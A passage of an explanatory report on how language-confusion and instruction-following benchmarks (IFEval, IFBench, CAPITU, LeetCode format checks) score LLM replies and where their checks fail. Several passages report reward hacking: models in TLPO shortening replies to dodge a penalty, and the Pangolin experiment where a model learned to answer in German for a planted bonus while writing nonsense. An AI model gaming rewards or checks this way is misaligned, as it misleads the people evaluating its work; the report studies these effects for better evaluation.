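*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which counts lines and words to measure how often models answer in the wrong language or mix languages by mistake. The benchmark covers 15 languages and has two kinds of prompt. In the 2,600 monolingual prompts, the user writes in the language they expect the answer in. In the 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, the user writes in English and asks for an answer in another language, for example with "Respond in French".

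The researchers split each reply into lines and ran fastText on every line of more than four words, because it is less precise on shorter ones. They then looked for stray foreign words in the replies whose lines had all passed. This gives two main measures:

- The line-level pass rate is the share of all replies that have no line in the wrong language.
- The word-level pass rate is the share of those remaining replies that have no stray foreign word.

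The results below are for chat versions of the models. The word-level column covers only languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

| Model | Lines, monolingual | Lines, cross-lingual | Words, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% | 95.0% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% | 94.0% |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3% | 95.4% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% | 98.1% |

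Marchisio and colleagues work at Cohere, which makes the Command models. Their most striking result is for Llama 3, made by Cohere's competitor Meta, which usually answered in English instead of the language asked for. The improvement from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 is far too large to be a detector error, and *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar improvement in the smaller 8-billion-parameter versions.

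The word-level pass rate covers only replies that passed at the line level. Llama 3 seems as good as Command R in the last column only because most of its replies had already been excluded. Marchisio and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 1 percent of Arabic prompts in Arabic and the rest in English. Its word-level pass rate could be 100 percent. To avoid rewarding this, they also report the harmonic mean of the line-level and word-level rates, which would be about 2 percent for this model.

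A reply fails if any line is in the wrong language, so the pass rate can be much lower than the share of correct lines. In the cross-lingual test, 53.4 percent of Llama 3's lines were in the right language, but 30.3 percent of its replies passed. The rule also puts long replies at a disadvantage because they have more places for a mistake. The benchmark limits replies to 100 tokens, but Marchisio and colleagues acknowledge that models that write less may still have an advantage.

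A model can learn to use this advantage. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four small models with a reward of +1 for a reply without language confusion and −1 for a reply with it. Two models' replies became much shorter almost immediately, and a third's shrank to about three quarters of their original length. Choo and colleagues think the models were avoiding the penalty by writing less, and left these runs out of their main comparison.

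### When is an English word a mistake?

A check can't simply fail every reply that contains an English word, because people use "AI" when writing in Japanese and "Software" when writing in German. For languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, Marchisio and colleagues look for words from an English dictionary but ignore its capitalized entries, which are often names or acronyms. This catches a Korean reply by Command R that has "would" in the middle of a sentence.

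For languages written in the Latin alphabet, the word-level check detects only characters from outside that alphabet. It catches Chinese characters in a Spanish paragraph but misses the English word "would" in a German one. The word-level pass rates for these languages are nearly all above 95 percent, partly because the check can't detect stray English words, the most likely mistake.

Choo and colleagues show that the pass rate depends heavily on whether English is allowed. They tested four models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, using a detector that checks whether the characters of each word belong to the right script. Before any extra training, 96.68 percent of replies passed if English was allowed and 63.27 percent if it wasn't. Their own training method raised the more lenient figure by only 2.5 points.

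They prefer the lenient rule because English is common in technical terms, abbreviations and section headings. But the rule allows any amount of English, so a reply written entirely in English would pass. Such replies were probably quite common. On a multiple-choice exam translated into the four languages, 98.15 percent of replies passed the lenient rule. Under the strict rule, about 42 percent of the words in the replies failed, which is far too many to be technical terms and headings. A rule that allowed up to, say, 10 percent English would accept abbreviations without accepting whole paragraphs of English.

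Choo and colleagues also inspected 10,937 cases that their detector had flagged as confusion and found that only 9 were flagged wrongly, mostly because of unusual emoji. They call these errors false positives because the detector looks for confusion. In this report, the same errors are false negatives because a pass means that the model followed the instruction.

This is strong evidence that the detector's flags are nearly always right, but it doesn't show how much confusion the detector misses. Choo and colleagues say it misses practically nothing, since every character has a known script. But Persian and Arabic share a script, so a Persian sentence in an Arabic reply could pass. The detector also skips words that start with a capital letter, so it would miss a stray "However". Finding such misses would require reading replies that passed.

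Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, did not use the Language Confusion Benchmark because they found that some of its prompts require a mixture of languages and that its detector sometimes makes mistakes. Instead, they asked models to translate sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They kept only the sentences whose human translation had no Latin letters, so they counted any Latin letter in the model's translation as an error.

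By this measure, 0.35 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's translations had an error, compared with 0.50 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67 percent for GPT-5-Chat and 5.07 percent for Qwen3-235B. That last model comes from Zhang and colleagues' own team at Alibaba. All four were leading models in 2025, but newer ones have since replaced them. Some of the errors may be harmless, because another good translator might have left a company's name in Latin letters. With rates this low, a few such cases could change the order of the top three models.

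### Replies that confuse an identifier

Short replies are the most common problem. "Paris" is a correct answer in English, French and German, so a program can't identify the language from that word alone. *Language Identification with a Reciprocal Rank Classifier* (2021) tested samples of 64 and 16 characters and found that two popular identifiers, fastText and langid, became especially weak at recognizing English. This matters because a model that fails to follow an instruction to use another language usually answers in English.

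Accuracy also depends on the number of candidate languages. The survey *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018) compares two methods that did about equally well with six languages. With 285 languages and 70 characters of text, one was almost 85 percent accurate and the other only slightly over 60 percent. An evaluator who expects either German or English can therefore make a check more accurate by comparing only the probabilities for those two languages, but the check will then mislabel a reply in Dutch.

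Closely related languages, such as Sesotho, Setswana and Sepedi, can be hard to tell apart because they share many character sequences. In *Improved Text Language Identification for the South African Languages* (2017), a classifier given just 15 characters chose the right language family 99.2 percent of the time but the right language only 93.0 percent.

The mistakes add up when one of the related languages is much more common. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a huge collection of web text sorted by language, native or fluent speakers read samples in 23 languages. They found few wrong labels in most languages, but the "Bosnian" texts were mostly Serbian and the "Asturian" texts were often Spanish. If the web had 1,000 Spanish pages for every Asturian one, an identifier that mislabelled 0.5 percent of the Spanish pages as Asturian would collect five Spanish pages for each real Asturian page. Similarly,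 if a model nearly always answered in Spanish when users asked for Asturian, most of the replies that passed the check would be Spanish replies mislabelled as Asturian.

For rare languages, the identifier may also have been trained on unusual text. *CommonLID* (2026) reports that GlotLID, a widely used identifier, has only the Bible as training data for most of the rarer languages it covers. GlotLID scores well on Bible translations, but it would probably do worse on a chatbot's advice about a phone contract.

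A language identifier can mislabel a reply that consists mostly of names or quotations. If a user asks in German for a book to read, a model might answer "Lies *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*" The reply is in German ("Lies" means "read"), but an identifier would almost certainly label it as English because of the title. Program code causes similar problems. Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that called for code, lists or one-word answers, which makes their scores more trustworthy but leaves out much of what people ask assistants to do.

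A reply can also change language within a line. In an example from Marchisio and colleagues, Mixtral is listing uses for oil and switches from Chinese to German halfway through the first item. An identifier that gives each line a single label may label this one as either language. If it labels the line Chinese, the word-level check would probably miss the German too, because in Chinese text it looks only for English words.

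Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, as in "Aap kaise hain?" ("How are you?"). A reply in the same style will probably satisfy them, but it will fail a check that looks for Hindi's usual script. CLD3 labels Hindi in Latin letters `hi-Latn`, so a program that accepts only `hi` will fail the reply even when CLD3 identifies it correctly.

### The right language and the wrong answer

If a user asks how to file taxes and the model replies "Das Wetter ist heute schön" ("The weather is nice today"), the reply passes a check for German even though it doesn't answer the question.

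Marchisio and colleagues' results suggest that a high language-identification score can be misleading. They tested base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. On monolingual prompts in six Asian and Middle Eastern languages, the base version of Llama 2 70B had a line-level pass rate of 98.5 percent, compared with 6.0 percent for the chat version, which kept switching to English. But base models often don't answer the question, and one that responded to a Korean question with more Korean questions would get a perfect score.

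*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, calls language confusion arguably a more fundamental measure than task performance. This is reasonable in one respect, since a correct answer is useless to someone who can't read it. But a high pass rate only shows that users could read the replies, so an evaluator still needs to check their content separately.

The opposite mistake is to treat a reply in the wrong language as a wrong answer. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) put an irrelevant Hindi sentence before factual questions, and Llama-3.1-8B then wrote 58 percent of its replies in Hindi's script. Automatic exact-match scoring put the model's hallucination rate at 71 percent. The researchers then read 148 of the replies in Hindi script, all to questions that the model had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence.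 Of these, 120 were still correct, and the adjusted hallucination rate was 47 percent.

In a later experiment with Pangolin, Berglund and colleagues made a German detector part of a training reward. They asked LLaMA-7B how Pangolin would review various films in one sentence, and rewarded each reply *y* as follows:

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × is_german(y)

The sentiment score ran from 0 to 1 and was higher for more positive reviews. The German score was 1 for a reply in German and 0 for anything else. The prompts were in English and asked only for a review, so a model was unlikely to discover the bonus by chance. The researchers planted it as a small-scale test of reward hacking, to see whether a model that had read about Pangolin would find it.

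The model that had read the descriptions of Pangolin found the bonus for replying in German. After 500 training steps, 88 percent of its replies were in German and its average reward was 9.16. A model that had not read the descriptions never found the bonus, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. The bonus accounted for about 8.8 points of the first model's reward, which leaves an average sentiment score of only about 0.36. The low score may partly reflect the sentiment classifier, which was trained on English film reviews.

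One of the German replies describes *Requiem for a Dream*, a film about four drug addicts, as the fascinating story of a love affair between a murderess and a "Drogentrüffler", a made-up word that means something like "drug truffler". The film has no murderess, but the reply received a reward of 10.333. An English reply that called *Candyman* "an amazing movie that is both thrilling and engaging" received 0.978.

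## Counting words, commas and keywords: the IFEval family of checks

Most of the instructions in IFEval, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, can be checked exactly, for example by counting commas, whereas identifying a language involves guesswork. IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, each checked by its own program. The types include word, sentence and paragraph counts, required and forbidden words, capital letters, bullet points, valid JSON, a fixed closing phrase and the language of the reply. Inspect Evals' documentation page *IFEval* gives an example prompt that asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with at least 300 words, no commas and at least three highlighted sections.

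Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by adding one to three randomly chosen instructions to a simple task. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the prompts, then checked every prompt by hand. Each prompt comes with settings for the checking programs, such as "at least" and "300" for the word counter. The programs use only these settings, not the prompt's wording, so a wrong setting makes them test for something the user never asked for.

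IFEval reports accuracy at two levels. If a model's summary of Raymond III has 320 words and three highlighted sections but contains a comma, the model gets credit for two of the three instructions at the instruction level. It gets no credit at the prompt level, because a prompt counts only if the reply passes every check.

### Four of the programs

In outline, four of the 25 checks work like this:

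```
word count    len(re.findall(r"\w+", reply)) >= n
no commas     "," not in reply
end phrase    reply.strip().strip('"').lower().endswith(phrase.lower())
language      langdetect.detect(reply) == code    (pass if detection fails)
```

The word counter treats any unbroken run of letters, digits or underscores as a word. Hyphens, apostrophes and decimal points break a run, so "well-known", "don't" and "3.5" each count as two words, where a word processor would count one. A summary of Raymond III that a word processor counts as 290 words would therefore reach the minimum of 300 if it contained ten contractions. If the prompt set an upper limit instead, those contractions could make an acceptable reply fail. The difference matters little unless the reply is close to the limit.

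The comma check looks only for the ordinary comma used in English. A response fails if it contains one, even inside a number such as "1,000".

The end-phrase check removes spaces and quotation marks from the ends of the reply, ignores capital letters, and tests whether the reply ends with the required phrase. Google Research (2024) published the code with unit tests, short examples that the program must grade correctly. In one, the required phrase is "This is the end." and a reply ending "I am required to say that this is the end." passes. Most readers would probably accept this reply, even though the prompt asks for the exact phrase and the reply works it into a longer sentence.

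The language check runs langdetect on the whole reply and compares the detected language with the one requested. If langdetect can't identify a language, as with a row of dashes, the reply passes. An empty reply, however, fails every instruction, because the scoring program from Google Research tests for empty replies before it runs any checks.

The instruction forbids any other language, but a checker that gives the whole reply a single label can't test for that. The unit tests don't enforce the ban literally either, since they rightly require a Spanish sentence that mentions McDonald's to pass.

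### Strict and loose scoring

The strict scoring described so far runs each check on the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues found that this wrongly failed some replies, such as the email whose closing sentence was in bold, so they added a loose score, which passes an instruction if any of eight versions of the reply passes. Four of these are the original reply, the reply without its first line, the reply without its last line and the reply without either. The other four are copies of these with every asterisk removed.

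The edits are meant to ignore bold text and remarks such as "Sure, here it is:" or "Hope it helps." They also let through replies that break the instruction as written:

| Instruction | Reply | Why it passes loosely |
|---|---|---|
| Use no commas | "Sure, here it is:" and then a poem without commas | The program drops the first line |
| End with this phrase and nothing after it | The phrase, then "Hope it helps." on a new line | The program drops the last line |
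| Exactly three bullet points | Four bullet points and nothing else | The program drops the first bullet point |
| Fewer than 100 words | Three paragraphs of 95 words each | The program drops the first and last paragraphs |

The last row shows the most serious problem. The code treats everything up to a line break as one line, and chat models usually put a whole paragraph on one line, so removing a line can remove a whole paragraph. A reply of 285 words can therefore pass a limit of 100. Zhou and colleagues warn that removing the first line can produce false positives on word counts, and they present the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

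The code also lets each instruction pass on a different version of the reply. Suppose a user asks for fewer than 100 words and a postscript, and the model writes 95 words followed by a 12-word postscript. The full reply passes the postscript check, and the version without its last line passes the length check. The code therefore counts both instructions as followed, although no version of the reply follows both.

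Loose scoring can still fail a good reply, so it isn't quite the test "for an upper bound for following instructions" that a comment in the code describes. It removes asterisks but not underscores, which can also mark italics, so a closing phrase italicized with underscores fails both strict and loose scoring.

The choice between strict and loose scoring made little difference in the original paper, where GPT-4's prompt-level score was 76.9 percent under strict scoring and 79.3 percent under loose. It can matter more when models have different formatting habits, as in *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese. Its prompts contain up to four instructions each and ask for short texts about eight classic Brazilian novels, and its loose score uses similar edits.

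| Model | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.5% | 84.0% |

Most of the team works at Maritaca AI, which makes Sabiazinho-4. According to the paper's summary of the results, Sabiazinho-4 surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.5. It leads by one point under strict scoring but trails by six points under loose scoring.

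Much of the difference seems to come from headings. One prompt told the model to begin with the word "Observando". Claude Haiku 4.5 put a heading above its text, and the heading began with "Observando" too, but the check failed the reply because a heading starts with a "#" sign in the raw output. The same thing happened on 13 prompts. Which score is fairer depends on where the reply is going, since a chat window that displays the heading properly shows "Observando" as the first word, while a program that expects plain text receives the "#" as a stray symbol.

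### Scores near the ceiling

IFEval no longer separates the best models well. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured GPT-5 at 95.9 percent on a version of the benchmark with some faulty prompts corrected. That is about 22 failures in 541 prompts, so later models have very little room to score higher.

IFBench, which appeared in 2025, is the harder successor to IFEval. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, and as in IFEval, a program checks each type. According to EvalScope's documentation page *IFBench*, the benchmark was meant to counter overfitting and contamination, since models may have been trained on IFEval's instruction types or even on its prompts. A model trained many times on "no commas" may still do badly on a constraint it wasn't trained on. Researchers still report results on both benchmarks,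 as in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (August 2026).

A model that scores near 96 percent may still be unreliable on a given instruction. Dong and colleagues wrote nine variants of every IFEval prompt. Some reword the prompt, some change a limit or the task, and some add a requirement that the checking programs ignore. GPT-5 passed the original and all nine variants for 78.4 percent of the prompts.

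Some of the drop from 95.9 to 78.4 percent is expected because a model has to pass all ten prompts in a set. A model that passed each prompt independently with a probability of 95.9 percent would pass all ten only 66 percent of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, which means its failures were concentrated in certain sets. For a few models, Dong and colleagues also sampled ten replies to the same prompt. Llama 3.3 70B passed 92.1 percent of the single prompts, gave ten passing replies to the same prompt 85.6 percent of the time, and passed all ten variants 71.0 percent of the time. Comparing 85.6 with 71.0 percent is more useful for judging the effect of the variants, although some of them may simply be harder.

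Errors in the checks build up in the same way. If a program wrongly failed 1 percent of good replies at random, a perfect model would fail about 10 percent of its sets of ten replies. A checker that is accurate enough for an average over prompts may be too inaccurate for a measure that requires every reply in a set to pass.

### Faults in the prompts and programs

Before writing the variants, Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval, drawing on complaints from its users. They list 49 prompts that needed changes, about 9 percent of the benchmark, and also repaired one of the programs.

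That program counts how often a letter appears. One prompt asks for a tweet with at least four hashtags, and the settings specify "#" as the character to count. But the program only supported the letters a to z, so it couldn't check this instruction. Dong and colleagues extended it to accept any character.

In five prompts, the wording and the settings contradict each other. One asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but its settings require fewer than six, so a model that does what the user asked will normally fail. The most likely explanation is that somebody, or the language model that reworded the prompts, changed the wording but not the settings. Dong and colleagues changed the wording to match the settings.

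No reply can follow all the instructions in six more prompts. One tells the model to repeat the request word for word and also to avoid commas, but the request contains a comma. Every reply fails strict scoring, but one that repeats the request on the first line and then tells a story without commas can pass loose scoring, because the full reply passes the repetition check and the reply without its first line passes the comma check. The same prompt asks for a title in double angle brackets and includes a bracketed example. Since the unit tests accept a title anywhere in the reply, repeating the request also passes the title check, even if the model doesn't write a title for the story.

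These eleven prompts are 2 percent of the benchmark. They hardly mattered in 2023, when GPT-4 failed almost a quarter of the benchmark, but they do now that the best model fails only 22 prompts.

Most of the other corrections are less important. In 29 prompts, the user asks for a reply in capitals or in lower case, and the program also requires the reply to be in English, which the prompt doesn't mention. A model will nearly always answer an English prompt in English, but the requirement may still cause correct replies in capitals to fail. IFEval's all-capitals check uses langdetect to confirm that the reply is in English, and Berglund and colleagues found in the Pangolin study that langdetect misidentifies text that is mostly in capitals.

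Dong and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 79.7 percent on the all-capitals instruction and 93.0 percent on the all-lowercase one. The all-capitals instruction also had the largest drop of all 25 types when a model had to pass all ten variants. The researchers suggest that models may not be trained well enough to recognise which tokens contain lowercase letters. They may be right, but the detector could also be the cause. Reading a few dozen of the failed replies would show which is more common, because any reply that is in English and entirely in capitals did follow the instruction.

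Some mismatches aren't on the list. One prompt asks the model whether it considers itself smart, offers three answers, and ends with "Just choose one phrase from above as your answer." The unit tests for this type of instruction require the checker to pass a reply that says "My answer is no." and then continues for two more sentences, though a user who wanted only the phrase would call that a failure.

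### Commas, capitals and words in other languages

Translating the prompts is not enough to make IFEval work in another language, because the programs contain assumptions about English. If a programmer left them as they are, several would fail in ways that have nothing to do with the model:

| Instruction | Language | What the English rule does |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 words | Japanese | Counts a run of characters between punctuation marks as one word, so most good replies fail |
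| At least 100 words | Hindi | Splits words at vowel signs, so replies that are too short can pass |
| Use no commas | Japanese, Arabic | Misses "、" and "،", so a reply full of commas passes |
| Use only lowercase letters | Japanese, Arabic, Hindi | Fails every reply written in the language's own script |
| Don't use the word "talo" (house) | Finnish | Misses "talossa" (in the house) and other inflected forms |

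The Hindi error occurs because the checks are written in Python, whose definition of a word character excludes the signs Hindi uses for most vowels. The word हिन्दी ("Hindi") contains three consonant letters separated by excluded signs, so the rule counts it as three words.

The lowercase check fails for Japanese, Arabic and Hindi because Python's test for lowercase text requires at least one letter that has a lowercase form, and letters in these languages have no upper or lower case. A reader might say the instruction is trivially satisfied or makes no sense, but would hardly say the model broke it. The sensible solution is to drop the instruction for these languages.

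For forbidden words, the unit tests require whole-word matching, so a ban on "transform" does not apply to "Transformer". This seems reasonable in English. But Finnish often uses noun endings where English uses prepositions, so a model told not to use the Finnish word for "house" could use inflected forms of it in every sentence and still pass.

The settings need translating as well. If the Finnish prompt asks for a Finnish keyword but the settings still contain the English one, the program will look for the wrong word. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), a study of a model for Finnish and English, translated the prompts with DeepL. The researchers dropped 31 prompts that required some other language, leaving 510, and reported only strict scores. Because those prompts are missing, the result isn't directly comparable with a score on the English original, even if the translation has no errors.

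Other projects wrote new instructions. *M-IFEval*, by Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, covers French, Japanese and Spanish, and combines general instructions with others specific to each language. Bonás and colleagues wrote all 59 of their instruction types for Portuguese. Some of these limit the number of words ending in "-mente", the equivalent of English "-ly", or require a certain number ending in "-inho" or "-inha", which usually mark something small or dear. The check accepts any word with the right ending, including "vinho" (wine), which is not a diminutive. That is fair as long as the prompt asks for the ending and not for a diminutive.

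Some ambiguity remains even when instructions are written for one language. One of the Portuguese checks forbids first-person pronouns, which include "nos" ("us"). But "nos" is also a contraction meaning "in the", as in "nos momentos" ("in the moments"). The program's rule for telling the two apart sometimes fails.

### How often do human readers agree?

Zhou and colleagues' paper doesn't compare the IFEval programs with human verdicts, but the makers of some later benchmarks have done so. For LexInstructEval, which tests instructions about individual words, the reported agreement between the program and human readers was 97 percent on a sample of 500. That leaves about 15 disagreements, and the agreement figure alone doesn't show whether they raise or lower the scores.

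Bonás and colleagues checked 100 of the program's verdicts, 53 passes and 47 fails, on replies from six models. They chose the verdicts to cover different types of instruction and levels of difficulty. One annotator judged whether each reply followed the instruction, without seeing the program's verdict, and matched it 92 times.

| | Annotator passes | Annotator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program passes** | 53 | 0 | 53 |
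| **Program fails** | 8 | 39 | 47 |
| **Total** | 61 | 39 | 100 |

All eight errors were false negatives. In five, the settings required a minimum number of bullet points, but the prompt given to the model specified only a bulleted list. Two came from "nos", and one from a connecting word or phrase missing from the program's list.

The paper calls this an 8 percent false negative rate, but the eight errors are 8 percent of all 100 verdicts, including those on the 39 replies that deserved to fail. The program passed 53 of the 61 replies that the annotator passed, so its recall in this sample was 87 percent. Of the 47 automatic fails, 8 were wrong, or 17 percent.

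Recall in the benchmark as a whole is probably much better than 87 percent. The researchers deliberately included almost as many fails as passes in their sample, whereas these six models passed about 92 percent of the individual instructions in the single-prompt test. At that rate, 100 ordinary verdicts would include about 8 fails. If 17 percent of those are wrong, there are about 1.4 errors, and recall is between 98 and 99 percent. This fits Bonás and colleagues' own estimate that fixing the errors would raise most models' strict scores by 1 to 2 points. The figure is rough, because the sample was also balanced by type of instruction, and five of the eight errors came from a single program.

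The audit by Bonás and colleagues found wrongful fails but no wrongful passes, but its sample is too small to establish their conclusion that the scores are lower bounds. If 2 percent of the automatic passes were wrong, there would still be about a one in three chance of finding none among the 53 checked. Because passes are much more common than fails in the benchmark, that 2 percent would amount to 1.8 wrong verdicts in every 100, more than the 1.4 wrongful fails, and the scores would be slightly too high. The section on validation covers how to put an upper limit on an error rate when an audit finds no errors.

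The claim also holds only for the instruction the annotator was judging. A reply can satisfy every constraint and still ignore the request, and this problem gets worse when developers train on the checks.

In a third audit, *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models prompts that combined up to 20 instructions at random. The models followed about 96 percent of instructions given one at a time, but only 20 to 60 percent when given 20 at once. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because random combinations can include conflicting demands such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words".

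An early trial audit changed 8.0 percent of the programs' verdicts. The researchers then made the checks more tolerant of formatting, for example by accepting any kind of bullet and ignoring code fences (the lines of backticks before and after a block of code). Next, they labelled about 500 replies by hand without seeing the verdicts. The labels covered 19 of the 22 programs, with 15 to 31 for each.

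The labels exposed another bug, in the program that checks whether a title has at most ten words. The program took the first line of the reply as the title, so if a reply began with a code fence, it counted the fence as a short title and passed the reply. Anand and Chattaraj corrected this and regraded the stored replies, after which 18 of the 19 programs agreed with the human labels every time.

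The remaining program checks whether a reply names at least two sources. It agreed on 12 of 15 replies, and all three errors were false negatives. This check comes closest to requiring an understanding of the text, because a name can be a source, a subject or an example, and no list or pattern covers every way of mentioning a source.

These are good results, but the title program got a perfect score partly because the researchers had fixed it in response to the audit, so a fresh sample would be a better test. They also labeled only a few replies per program, and they say the three programs they only spot-checked still need a full audit.

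They suggest that any remaining errors cancel out when models are compared, which is true only if the errors affect all the models equally. That can't be assumed, because in *CAPITU* one company's models kept adding headings and the Sabiá-4 generation apparently didn't.

A checking program's assumptions can also affect conclusions about the instructions. Anand and Chattaraj looked for pairs of instructions that a model can follow separately but not together. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two strongest conflicts was between "output valid JSON" and the ten-word limit on the title. The model always followed each instruction when it was given alone, but never followed both when they were given together.

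This may have more to do with line breaks than with the model. If the whole JSON reply is on one line, the program treats it all as the title and rejects it as too long. If the same reply is spread over several lines, the first line is usually just an opening brace, which is presumably short enough to pass. A reader would ignore the line breaks and look for a short title inside the JSON.

### Should a language model do the counting?

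An LLM judge could replace these programs and would not make mistakes over a code fence or an underscore, but when the two disagree about a countable rule, the judge is usually wrong. The program applies a fixed definition of a word to every part of the reply. If it counts 150 words and the judge rates the reply as within a 100-word limit, the judge is wrong under any reasonable definition of a word.

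Close to the word limit, IFEval and a judge may disagree because they count words differently. A reply with 98 words by a word processor's count may have 103 by IFEval's, because IFEval counts each of the reply's five contractions as two words. A judge that passes the reply may be applying the definition the user had in mind, and a human reader has to decide which definition the user meant.

The program was wrong about 3 of 15 replies, so when it disagrees with the judge on a rule like "name at least two sources", the disagreement isn't evidence against the judge. Someone needs to read the reply before deciding which verdict to trust.

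Language models have trouble counting partly because they process text as tokens, which don't line up with words or letters. In *CAPITU*, the hardest instruction was to write an exact number of words, with an average success rate of 21.1 percent across 18 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked for exactly 180 words, wrote 148. Counting the words in a finished text is easier than writing to a target, so these figures don't show how often a judge would miscount. But the judge also works with tokens, and a long reply gives it more chances to miscount.

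A judge that can run code avoids this by writing its own word counter. The evaluator then needs to read that code, since the judge may write a counter that treats "don't" as one word in one evaluation and a counter that treats it as two in the next.

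## Format matching: finding the answer where the model was told to put it

IFEval's JSON check only tests whether a reply is valid JSON. Many other evaluations require a format because a program needs it to find the answer. The prompt instructs the model to put its answer in a fixed place, such as after "Answer:", in a named field of a JSON object, or inside a box in LaTeX, a notation for typing formulas. The program extracts whatever is there and compares it with the correct answer on file, called the reference answer. If it finds nothing, it usually scores the reply as wrong.

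Suppose the question is which of four planets is the largest, and the options are (A) Mars, (B) Jupiter, (C) Venus and (D) Earth. The prompt tells the model to end with "Answer:" and a letter. The scoring code might be:

```
match = re.search(r"Answer: ([A-D])$", reply.strip())
score = 1 if match and match.group(1) == "B" else 0
```

| Reply | Format followed? | Answer right? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
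| `Jupiter is the largest. Answer: B` | yes | yes | 1 |
| `Venus is the largest. Answer: C` | yes | no | 0 |
| `It's Jupiter, so I'd choose B.` | no | yes | 0 |
| `It's Venus.` | no | no | 0 |
| `Jupiter is the largest. **Answer:** B` | yes, to a reader | yes | 0 |

A reply scores 1 only if the model followed the format and got the answer right, and a 0 doesn't show which of the two went wrong. The score wrongly fails the third reply if it is meant to measure knowledge, and the second if it is meant to measure instruction following. The last reply fails on either measure because the pattern requires a space after the colon, but the reply has asterisks there.

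If following the template and answering correctly are independent, a model's average score is the product of the two rates. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and follows the template 80 percent of the time would score 72 percent, below a model that is right 75 percent of the time and always follows the template.

### Did GPT-4 get worse at writing code?

In 2023, a score of this kind helped convince many people that ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. One test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs programmers' solutions against its own tests. The researchers asked for the code only, submitted each reply exactly as the model wrote it, and counted it as "directly executable" if LeetCode accepted it. The share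 of directly executable replies fell from 52 to 10 percent for GPT-4 and from 22 to 2 percent for GPT-3.5.

In the paper's example, GPT-4 wrote almost the same code both times, but in June it put the code in a code fence, a pair of backtick lines that chat windows use to display code in a box. Python can't run the backticks, so LeetCode rejected the whole reply. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes the programmer Simon Willison as saying that a decent portion of the paper's criticism was about these backticks.

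The article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the newer model had lost credit for trying to be more helpful. It distinguished capability (what a model can do) from behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt) and argued that only the behavior had changed. Its complaint that the researchers had not evaluated whether the code was correct isn't quite right, because LeetCode accepts only code that passes its tests. But a correct solution inside a code fence counted as a failure, so the published figures couldn't show whether the code had improved.

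Removing the fences settled this. A post in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the result: LeetCode accepted 26 of the March solutions, 5 of the June ones as written, and 35 of the June ones after the repair. Durner, in *ChatGPT Getting Dumber*, a blog post that is scathing about the paper, credits the repair to Simon Boehm. Chen and colleagues included the same comparison in a later version:

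| Model | As written | Without the non-code text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The extra text had hidden 30 correct solutions by the June version of GPT-4. It had also exaggerated the difference between the two models in March, when GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 30 points with replies scored as written but by only 6 with the extra text removed. Most of that lead therefore came from obeying "the code only". With 50 problems, luck could explain part of the rise from 26 to 35 correct solutions, but not the fall from 26 to 5 usable replies.

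Chen and colleagues replied that the code had become more correct, but that ignoring the format instruction was still a problematic change. They are right about a developer whose software runs each reply directly, since 26 working solutions would suddenly become 5. The critics conceded that software built on the model might break when its behavior changes. But they are right about someone who copies code out of a chat window, where the fence does no harm and the June version solved more problems.

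Neither side's argument supports the conclusion that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. James Zou, one of the paper's three authors, told Scientific American for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

The same paper reports a smaller formatting change with a larger effect. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer "yes or no" in square brackets for each of 200 research abstracts. Its compliance fell from 99.5 percent in March to 0.5 percent in June, because the June version capitalized the first letter of its answer. Most people would accept "[Yes]", and so would a program that ignored capitals.

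In another test, the format requirement favored the June version. The researchers used LangChain, a package for building software around language models, to have GPT-4 search Wikipedia and answer questions that required several facts. LangChain could read a reply only if the reply named an action in a set format. In one case, the March version correctly found that two people were both Democrats but left out the format, so LangChain returned an error instead of the answer. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 1.2 percent in March to 37.8 percent in June, and Chen and colleagues partly attribute the difference to format failures like this one.

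### How often the checks reject right answers

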